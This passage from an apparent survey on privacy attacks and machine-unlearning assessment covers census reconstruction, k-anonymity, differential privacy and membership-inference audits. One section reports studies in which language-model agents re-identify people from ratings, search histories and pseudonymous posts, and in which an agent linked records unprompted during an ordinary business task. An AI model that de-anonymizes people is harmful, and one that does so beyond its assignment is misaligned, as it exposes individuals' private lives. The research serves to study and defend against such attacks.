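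Much of the dispute is also about exact ages. Most of the block tables group adults by age, so nobody can recover exact ages from them. The final reconstructed records match the confidential ones 46.6% of the time if the exact age has to agree, and 91.9% of the time if only the age group does. (Guessing would also do better with age groups, so the 91.9% shouldn't be compared with the earlier 40.9%.) Ruggles and Van Riper themselves say that one of the tables can easily be rearranged into individual records with near-perfect accuracy. The two sides therefore agree more about reconstruction than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about whether it reveals anything an attacker couldn't have guessed.

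The Bureau responded by comparing the attack with two guessers. One is the simple attacker in Abowd and Hawes's account, who always guesses the block's most common group. The other guesses in proportion to the groups living there. The table gives the share of each method's guesses that were right. The most exposed people are those who differ from their block's most common group, are the only person of their sex and age group on the block, and live where only one reconstruction fits.

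| Targets and outside data | Attack | Most common group | Proportional guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed, census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

On average, the attack with commercial data is less accurate than guessing the majority, as the critics had said. For the most exposed people, the attack is right 19 times out of 20, while the majority guess is almost always wrong. By the Bureau's usual test this is a disclosure, because the tables would not contain such a record without the person's own census response. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that guessing the majority is not an attack, since the Bureau wants readers to be able to infer a block's majority.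 This makes the majority guess a suitable control.

The 95.4% still overstates how well a real attacker would do. It covers only people whom the commercial files placed on the right block, and the attacker doesn't know which entries those are. Only 37% of the commercial records had the right person, block, sex and age group. Even with the true census records in place of the reconstructed ones, only 49.4% of the attacker's matches overall would have been correct. The tables do leak information, but an attacker with the commercial data of 2010 would often have attached it to the wrong name.

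*It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census confidentiality, adds to the critics' argument by stating that there is no documented case of anyone outside the Bureau revealing an identified person's responses from decennial census data. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an insurer or a stalker who succeeded would have no reason to publish. Ruggles and Van Riper also doubt that anyone would go to the trouble of an attack to learn someone's age and race. Abowd and colleagues reply that other tables could expose an adopted child or a same-sex marriage, though they did not try to reconstruct those tables.

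### Language models as adversaries

The Weld, AOL and Netflix attacks each required a person with unusual skill or patience, and two studies from 2026 tested whether language models remove that requirement. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix attack with agents, models that can run programs and work through a task by themselves. The adversary holds a few of one person's ratings, with many scores off by a star and dates off by up to 21 days, and has to find that person among 1,000 anonymous records. The agents received only general instructions in plain language. The study compared them with the 2008 method, run with two settings for the dates.

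| Ratings known | 2008 method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |

With eight ratings every method works, so that row gives almost no evidence about which adversary is stronger. With two ratings, GPT-5 is far ahead. Ko and colleagues' summary compares its 79.2% with 56.0%, but the 56.0% comes from a setting that tolerates date errors of only 14 days, and 60.2% is the fairer comparison. Claude 4.5 was no better than the old method with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples because it often failed to single out one of several candidates. The pool of 1,000 is also about 480 times smaller than the original file. The experiment is good evidence that an adversary no longer needs to design an algorithm, but weaker evidence about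 how many Netflix subscribers he could find.

In the AOL experiment, the agent had a search history and access to the web, but no list of candidates. Ko and colleagues excluded histories in which users had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named 10 people whose identities the researchers could corroborate from public sources. That 25% rate can't be generalized to AOL users, because the researchers picked histories that looked promising. The people named also did not confirm the matches, as the woman in Lilburn had. In a smaller test with firmer ground truth, the agent correctly named one person from 30 masked ChatGPT conversations by at most 12 members of the researchers' own group.

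Agents sometimes linked records when nobody had asked them to. Ko and colleagues built pairs of small tables that shared exactly one person, and asked an ordinary business question that required both tables. Depending on the kind of clue, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, and GPT-5 in at most 5. When the researchers told Claude 4.5 to protect privacy, its success against a named target fell from 98% to 3%, but the share of legitimate tasks it completed also fell, from 99% to 45%. An adversary who runs his own agent would leave that instruction out.

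In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that identify people who write online under pseudonyms. They report precision, the share of the attacker's named matches that are right, and recall, the share of findable people he correctly names. An attacker can raise his precision by not naming anyone when he is unsure, but this lowers his recall. In one threat model, he has a summary of someone's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, and tries to find the person's real name. An agent with web access correctly named 226 of 338 people, a recall of 67% at 90% precision, at a cost of one to four dollars per person.

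In another threat model, the attacker starts from a named LinkedIn profile and looks for that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, Lermen and colleagues' system found 45.1% of 987 people, while an adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%. The old method needs structured data, and here it had only a list of 332 attributes such as cities and programming languages, so part of the gap reflects the new system's ability to read prose. But the old method also found almost nobody when both methods used the same film reviews from Reddit. The new system found only 2.8% of users in that test at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

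To know the right answers, Lermen and colleagues chose people who had linked their own accounts, then removed the links and other direct identifiers. These people were easier to find than most pseudonymous writers. The researchers concede that recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong matches should be similar for other writers. Precision may still be lower, because every target in the LinkedIn test had an account to find. With 45.1% recall at 99% precision, the attacker makes about 445 correct matches and 4 or 5 wrong ones. If the attacker searched for ten times as many people, none of the added people had an account, and the error rate stayed the same, there would be about 45 wrong matches and precision would fall to 91%.

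### What an unlearning test should specify

Adversaries in linkage attacks and unlearning tests both combine the release with auxiliary information, though the first tries to identify whose record it is and the second tries to infer a particular fact. The assessor should therefore state what the adversary already knows and test more than one level of knowledge. In the census attack, for example, better outside data raised precision from 41.2% to 77.9%, although the published tables stayed the same.

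More auxiliary information doesn't always mean a larger excess. Suppose the adversary wants the name of Camila's child, and the baseline is the same adversary without the model. The figures are invented.

| What the adversary knows | Without the model | With the unlearned model | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camila's name | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Also a marriage register naming Xavier | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
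| Also a school newsletter naming pupils and their mothers | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Someone who knows only her name wouldn't think to ask about Xavier, and someone who has the newsletter hardly needs the model. The danger comes from people who know something in between, and an assessor who tested only the extremes would pass the model. The Netflix file showed that any detail can serve as auxiliary information, so the levels of knowledge tested should include supporting facts that the developer has removed from the model but that anyone can find elsewhere.

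Each inference then needs to be checked against the truth and against chance. Checking the truth is usually easy because the developer knows which fact it removed. To check against chance, the assessor should compare the adversary's answers with the best guess available without the model, such as the most common answer among similar people, and count successes in the same way for both. Ruggles and Van Riper's control went wrong at this point. The assessor should also include targets with nothing to find, such as invented people who appear in no training data. If the adversary confidently names their children too, his answers about Camila deserve less weight. This applies equally when the adversary is a language model that judges what follows from the extracted facts. A blackmailer with one reliable answer may be more dangerous than a gossip with twenty doubtful ones, so the adversary should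 be free to decline to answer, and the assessor should report how many facts he gets at a high precision.

The results should cover the most exposed targets as well as the average. In the census these were people who differed from their neighbours. In an unlearning test they are probably people whose answer nobody would guess, and those with many supporting facts still in the model. The assessor has to define this group before seeing the results, because almost any model will look bad if it is judged only on the targets where it failed. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, a Census Bureau working paper, likewise says that disclosure measures in general should rest on objective criteria fixed in advance. The report should also give the size of the group, because a failure that affects three people in a thousand calls for a different remedy from one that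 affects half of them.

Finally, the assessor should expect **adversaries to improve after release**. In *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, a look back on a decade of such attacks, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019) wrote that attacks "only get better with time" and that designers often underestimate auxiliary data. They wanted data holders to prove that nobody can link their records, rather than leaving critics to prove otherwise. AOL's file was 20 years old when an agent found new people in it, and newer models have since overtaken those in both 2026 studies. A model that people have already downloaded could also face stronger attacks later.

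Nobody can test against a future adversary, but giving a current one extra auxiliary information can partly substitute for the future adversary's skill. In the Netflix experiment, the 2008 method improved from about 60% to 92% as the number of known ratings rose from two to four. GPT-5 reached 79% with two, so its better reasoning helped roughly as much as one additional rating. The Census Bureau similarly gave its attacker names and addresses of a quality that no outsider had in 2010. An assessor can give today's adversary one or two more supporting facts than he would plausibly have and check whether the model still passes.

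## Counting the candidates that remain, as k-anonymity does

Two rows of the clinic's file fitted Tom Beck and only one fitted Ana Ruiz, so the adversary learned her diagnosis but not his. In 1998, Latanya Sweeney, who had found Governor Weld's medical record, and the computer scientist Pierangela Samarati proposed a rule based on that difference. Their rule, k-anonymity, requires that at least k rows of a published file fit each person in it. An assessor of unlearning could similarly count the answers that an adversary can't rule out. But k-anonymity has since failed in several ways, and most of those failures would probably recur with a language model.

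### Generalizing a table until k = 3

A quasi-identifier is a set of attributes, such as birth date, sex and postcode, that an adversary can use in a linkage attack. A file is k-anonymous if every record has the same quasi-identifier values as at least k−1 others. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, illustrate this with nine invented patients, whose quasi-identifier is ZIP code and age:

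| Row | ZIP code | Age | Published ZIP code | Published age | Disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47677 | 29 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 2 | 47602 | 22 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 3 | 47678 | 27 | 476xx | 20–29 | Heart disease |
| 4 | 47905 | 43 | 4790x | 40 or over | Flu |
| 5 | 47909 | 52 | 4790x | 40 or over | Heart disease |
| 6 | 47906 | 47 | 4790x | 40 or over | Cancer |
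| 7 | 47605 | 30 | 476xx | 30–39 | Heart disease |
| 8 | 47673 | 36 | 476xx | 30–39 | Cancer |
| 9 | 47607 | 32 | 476xx | 30–39 | Cancer |

Every patient has a different ZIP code, so at first k = 1. Giving ages by decade changes nothing while the ZIP codes are exact. If the publisher also drops the last digit of each ZIP code, rows 1 and 3 match, but row 2 still matches no other row. Dropping a second digit for the patients under 40 gives row 2 a match, and merging the one patient in his fifties with those in their forties completes the last group. Now k = 3, so someone who knows a patient's ZIP code and age can pick the right row with a probability of at most 1/3.

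Suppose a neighbour knows that Bob is 27, lives in ZIP code 47678 and is in the file. She can't tell which of rows 1 to 3 is his, but all three list heart disease, so she learns that he has it. This is the homogeneity attack. In *ℓ-Diversity*, Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues estimate how often it would work on a file of 60,000 people in groups of five, if the sensitive attribute has three values unrelated to the quasi-identifier. All five members of a group would share a value with probability 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81, so the attack would expose about 740 people.

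### l-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed l-diversity to fix this. Each group must contain at least l "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute, so an adversary must rule out l−1 of them to be certain. Rows 7 to 9 contain only two diseases. If the neighbour knows that Carl is in one of those rows and has a very low risk of heart disease, she can conclude that he probably has cancer.

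One way to define "well-represented" uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share p of the group has each value, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

and the rule requires H to be at least log₂ l. In one of Machanavajjhala and colleagues' examples, a group has two cancer patients, one with heart disease and one with a viral infection. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so H is 1.5 bits. Since 2^1.5 is about 2.8, the group is 2.8-diverse, although it contains three diseases.

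Li and colleagues found weaknesses in this too. If the diagnoses in a group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group has three different values, but everyone in it has a stomach problem. Or if 1% of the people in a file have tested positive for a virus, a group in which half are positive is as diverse as possible, yet it raises each member's apparent chance of having the virus from 1% to 50%.

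Their own criterion, t-closeness, therefore requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute within each group to be within a distance t of its distribution in the whole file. The distance also depends on how similar the values are, so a group with only low salaries is further from the whole than one with mixed salaries. They treat the overall distribution as public, because any useful release would reveal it, and limit only what a reader learns beyond it. The Census Bureau similarly lets readers infer that a resident of Maine is probably White.

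### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

All three criteria apply to a single file. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) gives the example of a 28-year-old woman who has visited two hospitals, both of which publish anonymized records. Her employer knows her age and ZIP code, and knows that she went to both hospitals.

- In the first hospital's file, where k = 4, her group has one case of AIDS, one of heart disease and two viral infections.
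- In the second's, where k = 6, her group has one case of AIDS, one of flu, two of tuberculosis and two of cancer.

Only AIDS appears in both, so the employer knows her diagnosis. Both hospitals followed the rule, and neither could have seen the problem without the other's file.

Ganta's team measured how often this happens in two census files, treating occupation as the secret. From each file they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymized the samples separately with k = 5. Comparing the two groups a person fell into revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in the first file and about 60% in the second. It left four or fewer possible occupations for more than 60% of them in the first file and about 95% in the second. The first file had only 14 occupations and the second had 247, which probably explains much of the difference. When there are fewer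 occupations, two groups are more likely to share some by chance.

The adversary in these experiments knew who was in both samples and could always find their groups, so the percentages are probably near the upper end. Ganta and colleagues also point out that these criteria were not designed for independent releases. Adding l-diversity or t-closeness reduced the leak without stopping it, and made the groups much larger. With k = 10, the average group in the larger file had 45 people under k-anonymity alone, about 450 with l-diversity and nearly 1,300 with t-closeness.

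### Cohen's attacks

Practitioners kept using k-anonymity and defended it with two arguments that earlier attacks hadn't answered. The first was that nobody had broken a file that experts had anonymized in line with strict regulations. The second was that k-anonymity would protect people if the publisher treated every attribute as part of the quasi-identifier, because there would be no separate sensitive column for a homogeneity attack to exploit. Cohen (2022) set out to rebut both in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*.

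Cohen's practical attack used records of 476,532 students that Harvard and MIT had published from EdX, their online course platform. Privacy experts and lawyers had overseen the work and chosen k = 5. They applied it separately to 17 quasi-identifiers, such as the combination of a student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in one course. But 33,925 students were unique when Cohen combined all 17. Many students had left some details blank, and 9,125 were still unique if a blank could stand for anything.

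Cohen then paid about $120 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools. He used course certificates, which the publishers had not included in any quasi-identifier, to search for 135 of the students who were easiest to identify, and matched three to named profiles. All three had failed to finish at least one course, which their profiles didn't mention. He was 90–95% confident in the matches but couldn't confirm them, because an ethics board had told him not to contact the students. The match rate was low, but the case is still evidence that experts can misjudge what outsiders know, since students were posting their certificates publicly.

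His theoretical attack, which he calls downcoding, needs no outside data about any individual. It works against publishers who hide as little as possible. Suppose two records are otherwise identical, and the publisher has blanked the column that says whether each person is old. The publisher would not have needed to blank it if both people were old or if neither was, so exactly one of them is old.

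Cohen proved that on certain kinds of data, this reasoning lets a reader undo much of the generalization in a constant fraction of the records, even when every attribute is in the quasi-identifier. But he constructed the data for the proof, and as far as he knew, no free anonymization program guarantees that it hides only the minimum. He left tests on real software for later. The theorem shows that k-anonymity gives no general guarantee, but we can infer little from it about the risk to a typical file.

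### What defenders still claim

Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer think k-anonymity and differential privacy each have their own strengths and can reinforce each other. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez, 2025) defends a stronger version of k-anonymity, called probabilistic k-anonymity. It requires that an intruder have at most a 1/k chance of linking a record to the right person, whatever outside file of named people the intruder uses. To achieve this, the publisher groups similar records and randomly shuffles the quasi-identifiers within each group. Readers can't reverse a random shuffle, and Cohen says his downcoding attack doesn't apply to Anatomy, the earlier scheme this one is based on.

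They also apply the idea directly to unlearning:

1. The developer shuffles the training data in this way and trains a model on the result.
2. He saves a copy, then trains the model further on the original data to make it more accurate, and releases it.
3. When someone asks him to delete her data, he discards the released model, returns to the saved copy and trains that on everyone else's original data.

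The new model has seen her record only in shuffled form. With k = 30, the chance of linking it to her is at most 3.3%, well below the 9% limit that the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada recommend for clinical data. In tests on small models, an attacker trying to tell whether a deleted record had been in the training data did about as well as random guessing.

The proof assumes, however, that the adversary knows of no dependencies between the deleted data and the retained data. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the whole unlearning literature makes the same assumption, often without stating it. The assumption fails for the Flores family, because anyone who knows the rule about husbands and fathers knows such a dependency. A bound of 1/k on linking records therefore doesn't limit how well that person can infer who Camila's child is from facts 2 and 3.

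### Counting the answers to a question

The count can also apply to possible answers instead of records. Torra and Stokes (2018), in *A formalization of re-identification in terms of compatible probabilities*, define a candidate set as the records that a published record could have come from. An adversary with no reason to prefer one candidate gives each the same probability, so four candidates get 1/4 each.

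A model's answers are seldom so even. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that after questioning an unlearned model the adversary gives Wyatt a probability of 0.85 of being Camila's child, and three other names 0.05 each. The entropy is

H = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.85 bits

(It is a coincidence that this equals his probability for Wyatt.) There are at least three ways to state how many candidates remain:

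| Measure | Calculation | Candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names he can't rule out | Count them | 4 |
| Equally likely names with the same entropy | 2^0.85 | 1.8 |
| Equally likely names that would make his best guess as good | 1/0.85 | 1.2 |

A developer who had promised k = 4 would pass if the assessor only counted candidates, even though the adversary is nearly sure of the answer. The entropy figure also overstates the protection if the adversary needs only one guess, so the assessor should report the last figure as well. That figure needs a baseline, as t-closeness does. If the adversary would have chosen among 20 equally likely names without the model, the model has reduced his candidates from 20 to 1.2.

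In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) had already used entropy to evaluate unlearning. They asked an 8-billion-parameter language model five-option questions about real people and compared two ways of making it forget. Obfuscation trains the model on false details about the person, while their own method, flattening, trains it to give all the options in multiple-choice questions equal probability. The last column converts the average entropies into numbers of equally likely candidates.

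| Model | Right answers | Equivalent candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 74% | 1.2 |
| After obfuscation | 37% | 3.0 |
| After flattening | 19% | 5.0 |

Guessing would be right 20% of the time, so flattening looks complete and obfuscation doesn't. But flattening trains the model on nearly the same thing the test measures, so its score is weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

The results also show that entropy measures confidence, not accuracy. For one pair of people, obfuscation raised the equivalent count from 1.2 to 2.5, but the share of correct answers also rose, from 49% to 72%. The original model had been confident and often wrong. An assessor should therefore check how often the adversary's most likely candidate is correct before converting probabilities into a count.

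### What carries over to unlearning

A threshold such as "no answer more likely than one in five" is easy to state and check, and the limit for clinical data shows that regulators will accept a number of this kind. Looking at the whole group of alternatives is also worth keeping, because a direct test records only that the model did not say "Wyatt". If all the names it still produces are boys' names, it has revealed that Camila has a son, just as the group of stomach diseases revealed a stomach problem.

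The group is harder to define when the answer is free text. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a piece of knowledge can have many valid wordings and often no single correct answer. Suppose the model spreads its 0.85 evenly over five descriptions of the same boy, such as "Wyatt", "Wyatt Ross" and "Xavier's son". An assessor who treats these as different answers gets eight candidates, and the entropy rises to 2.8 bits, equivalent to about seven candidates, even though the adversary knows as much as before. Sun's team avoided the problem by supplying the options. That would work for a child's name, where the assessor could list other children in the town, but there is no such list for the steps for making a toxin.

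The count also leaves out what the adversary knows from other sources. If a model leaves four equally likely names and only one of them is on the local school's class list, an adversary who has the list is left with one candidate.

Repeated releases cause the same problem. Suppose two developers each hide the name of Camila's child among false names. One model leaves Wyatt, Noah, Leo and Omar as candidates, and the other leaves Wyatt, Sam, Hugo and Ivan. Each model passes at k = 4, but only Wyatt is on both lists, so comparing them reveals the name. Two versions of a single model could reveal it in the same way. Adding more false names would help only if some of them appeared on both lists.

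## Bounding what a release can reveal, as differential privacy does

k-anonymity and its successors set conditions on a single published file, which is why a second file can undo them. Differential privacy, which Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, instead sets a condition on the procedure that produces the release. The procedure must involve some randomness, and one person's record may change the probability of any result only by a limited factor. Researchers have adapted this to unlearning by limiting how far an unlearned model may differ from a retrained one. Neither limit stops an adversary from inferring a removed fact from the data that remain.

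### How far one record can shift a belief

Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a release, such as a table or a trained model. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by the presence of one person's record, and for any set T of possible releases,

P(M(D) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ T) + δ

When δ = 0, the record has no effect if ε = 0, and if ε = 1, no result can be more than e (about 2.72) times as likely with the record as without it.

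A clinic that wants to publish its number of smokers can achieve this by adding noise to the count. The usual choice for ε = 1 is Laplace noise, which becomes e times less likely with each whole step away from zero. An adversary knows of 40 smokers at the clinic and thinks there is a probability of 0.10 that Alice, who smokes, is the 41st. The clinic publishes 42.3. That number is one step closer to 41 than to 40, so it is e times as likely if Alice is a patient. The adversary multiplies his odds accordingly:

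(0.10 / 0.90) × 2.72 ≈ 0.30, which is a probability of 0.30 / 1.30 ≈ 0.23

Any published number above 41 would have the same effect, and any number below 40 would lower his belief to about 0.04. No release with ε = 1 and δ = 0 can move his belief further in either direction, as long as he considers Alice's presence independent of the other records.

The limit is looser for what a record contains. To get from a dataset in which Alice is ill to one in which she is healthy, one has to take out one record and put in another, and each step allows a factor of e. A suspicion of 0.10 that she is ill could therefore rise to 0.45. (Some definitions count replacing a record as a single step, so an assessor has to check which one a stated ε refers to.)

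The other parameter, δ, allows for outright failures. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With δ = 0.01 and 10,000 people, it would publish about 100 full records, so δ has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

Differential privacy also limits what someone can learn by comparing repeated releases. Two releases with ε = 1 have a combined ε of at most 2. To train a model with differential privacy, a developer restricts how much each training example can change the parameters and adds noise at every step. According to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2025), values of ε small enough to be meaningful can cause double-digit drops in accuracy.

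### A fact stated in ten records

The definition protects a record, but several records may state the same fact. If ten documents mention Camila Flores's child, getting from the dataset with all ten to the dataset with none takes ten steps. The factors multiply, so the limit for the whole group is

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(10ε)

At ε = 1, the bound for a group of ten records is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, which could raise a belief of 0.10 to more than 0.999. The allowance for failure also grows to about 12,800 times δ, so a δ of one in a million for a single record becomes more than 1% for the group.

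These are upper limits, and ten mentions among billions of documents may reveal much less, but the developer can't use the guarantee to prove that. He could set ε to 0.1 per document, which requires far more noise, or treat everything about Camila as one record, which requires finding it all. Neither approach helps much with hazardous knowledge that appears in thousands of papers, because differential privacy is meant to preserve whatever many records have in common.

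### Certified removal and (ε, δ)-unlearning

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record from the start. Someone who requests unlearning wants that influence to end only when she asks, so the developer has more freedom beforehand. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined a guarantee for this case. Let A be the training procedure and R a removal procedure that receives the trained model, the dataset D and the unwanted record x. R provides certified removal at level ε if, for every set T of possible models,

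e^−ε ≤ P(R(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The model after removal must therefore be almost as likely to turn out any given way as a model retrained without x. The original model can memorize x completely. Guo and colleagues give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives a new item the label of the most similar stored one. It is not differentially private, but deleting an example from it is perfect removal, with ε = 0. By contrast, a model trained with differential privacy satisfies certified removal even if the developer does nothing, because no single record had much influence on it.

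Their own method, for linear classifiers, makes one large correction to the parameters, which brings them close to where retraining would have put them. It relies on noise added during training to hide the remaining error.

Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, use a different comparison. Their (ε, δ)-unlearning covers a set U of records and compares

R(A(D), U) with R(A(D without U), nothing to delete)

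This definition compares two models that have both gone through the removal procedure, so a procedure that makes every model less accurate in the same way can satisfy it and still produce models very different from retrained ones. Because the definition covers the whole set of documents at once, the limit for ten documents is ε, not 10ε, if the request includes all ten.

| Guarantee | Model under test | Comparison | Before any request |
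| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy | Trained with the record | Trained without it | Every record has limited influence |
| Certified removal | After removal | Retrained without the record | No limit |
| (ε, δ)-unlearning | After removal | Trained without the records, then put through the same procedure | No limit |

Sekhari and colleagues also showed that unlearning can be easier than differential privacy. For a class of simple (convex) problems with n records and d parameters, their method can delete on the order of n/d^(1/4) records before accuracy suffers, while a differentially private method can delete only about n/d^(1/2). With a million records and 10,000 parameters, and ignoring constants, their method can delete 100,000 records and the differentially private one 10,000.

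A certificate also limits how much more an adversary can infer from the unlearned model than from a retrained one, though the limit is often loose. In the earlier worked case, the adversary found the target fact with probability 0.40 from the retrained model and 0.55 from the unlearned one. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, his chance of failure can drop from 0.60 to 0.60/e, or 0.22, so the certificate would allow a success rate of up to 0.78. The measured gap also sets a minimum for ε. The ratio 0.55/0.40 is 1.375, and its natural logarithm is 0.32, so a developer who claimed a smaller ε would be wrong.

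### What the retained records imply

No certificate of this kind limits the 0.40 itself, which comes from the retained data and remains even at ε = 0.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala, who had both worked on l-diversity, raised the same problem for differential privacy in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011). In one of their examples, Bob lives in a household of ten with a disease so contagious that either everyone has it or no one does. An agency publishes the number of cases at his address with Laplace noise. The definition treats Bob as one record, but a published number near 10 shows that he is almost certainly infected. The adversary's odds can change by a factor of up to e^(10ε), because Bob's infection status determines ten records. In another example, Bob introduces his friends to one another on a social network. The friendships he brought about remain after his account is deleted, and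 they are evidence that he was there.

They concluded that no definition can allow useful releases and also limit inference under every possible assumption about how the data arose. Their later framework, Pufferfish, therefore requires the publisher to state the assumptions. The publisher lists the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary should not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability models describing how the data might have come about. For every pair s₁ and s₂ and every model θ, the release may change the odds only by a limited factor:

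e^−ε ≤ [P(s₁ | release, θ) / P(s₂ | release, θ)] ÷ [P(s₁ | θ) / P(s₂ | θ)] ≤ e^ε

Differential privacy is the special case in which the records are independent. For the Flores family, s₁ could be that Wyatt is Camila's child and s₂ that he isn't. Suppose that under θ, a husband's child is also his wife's 90% of the time. If the adversary initially gives s₁ a probability of 0.05 and gets both supporting facts from a retrained model, he raises it to 0.90. This raises his odds 171-fold, so ε must be at least 5.1. The same model has an ε of zero under certified removal.

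This result is closer to what someone assessing inference wants to know, but it depends on θ, so someone has to specify how families, diseases or chemical facts depend on one another. The guarantee doesn't cover any dependency they miss, and Kifer and Machanavajjhala's impossibility result applies to a publisher who tries to cover every possible dependency.

Defenders of differential privacy reply that it is right to protect only what a person contributes. The nine relatives' records would suggest that Bob was ill even if he had refused to take part. To hide his illness completely, the agency would have to suppress his relatives' data, and they may want the outbreak known. This argument is convincing for a survey in which each person fills in one form, but less convincing for the social network, where Bob's contribution is spread over other people's records. The text that trains language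 models is more like the network, since other people probably wrote most of what it contains about Camila. To limit her contribution in a way that protects her, somebody must first decide which of those documents count as hers.

### Testing closeness when nobody can prove it

No developer can yet prove closeness to retraining for a large language model, so researchers test for it with membership inference. The attacker tries to tell items that the developer trained on and then removed from items the model never saw. Models tend to be more confident about their training data, and some of that confidence may survive the removal. The results also set a minimum for ε, because a certificate requires

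share of removed items detected ≤ e^ε × share of unseen items wrongly flagged + δ

If δ is negligible, an attack that detects 20% of the removed items and wrongly flags 1% of the others shows that ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.

*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called RULI. It measures whether an attacker can tell from the unlearned model that an item was once in its training data, and separately whether the model's output on a removed item differs from a retrained model's. Earlier tests often combined the two. The privacy test applies the unlearning procedure to both sides of its comparison, much as Sekhari and colleagues' definition does, while the comparison with retraining is closer to Guo's definition.

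Naderloui and colleagues trained 90 shadow models, which imitate the model under test. For each target item, some shadow models had unlearned it and others had never trained on it, which showed how confident a model usually is in each case. They then checked which case better fitted the output of the model under test. Their targets were 600 photographs that models memorize strongly, mixed with 600 that models hardly memorize. The table gives results for two unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would be 50% accurate and detect 1% of items.

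| Method | Test | Accuracy | Detected at 1% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pruning, then training on the retain set | Removed or never seen? | 54.4% | 1.4% |
| Pruning, then training on the retain set | Unlearned or retrained? | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| Scrub | Removed or never seen? | 65.5% | 11.8% |
| Scrub | Unlearned or retrained? | 67.4% | 8.8% |

(Scrub trains the model to change its answers on the forget set while keeping its answers on the retain set.) The pruned model is easy to distinguish from a retrained one, but the difference hardly helps an attacker identify the photographs the developer removed. A test of closeness alone would have rejected the pruned model for a difference that may not matter to the people in the photographs.

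The choice of targets mattered as much as the method. When the researchers used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, RULI detected 7% of randomly chosen photographs at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 22.75% of strongly memorized photographs. On CIFAR-10, it detected about 12 times as many strongly memorized images as an attack that applied one rule to all items. In small language models, it detected up to 54% of removed seven-token sequences. Naderloui and colleagues warn that training so many shadow models may be impractical for the largest language models.

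Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, use even more exposed targets. They point out that a model often behaves as if it was trained on a text when it was trained only on similar ones, so texts chosen for removal are hard to tell from unseen texts even before unlearning. Their audit, U-LiRA+, therefore inserts texts with wrong labels into the training data, such as an enthusiastic film review marked as negative. A model is unlikely to give the wrong label unless it was trained on that example. They trained two language models of 1.3 and 1.4 billion parameters to predict the age or income of the writers of synthetic comments, then used unlearning to remove the mislabelled comments.

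In one case, gradient ascent appeared to cut detection from 21.01% to 1.63% in an older audit, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23% of the texts after unlearning, which implies an ε of at least 5. The highest detection rate the researchers report is over 70%. Retraining removed the texts thoroughly.

These are worst cases by design, and mislabelled comments are not typical of what people ask developers to remove. Du and colleagues also choose texts that nobody could infer from the rest of the data, so that any trace must come from memorization, which excludes the problem that the Flores family illustrates. A low score on their audit is good evidence that the model no longer retains the text, but no evidence that an adversary can't infer its contents.

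They also attacked systems by comparing the models before and after unlearning, and retraining did not protect against this. In a test with 64 audited texts, an attacker using only the models' output scores could correctly identify about 27 removed texts for each mistake. An attacker with access to the parameters of both models could recover about 80% of the words of a removed text in the most favourable cases.

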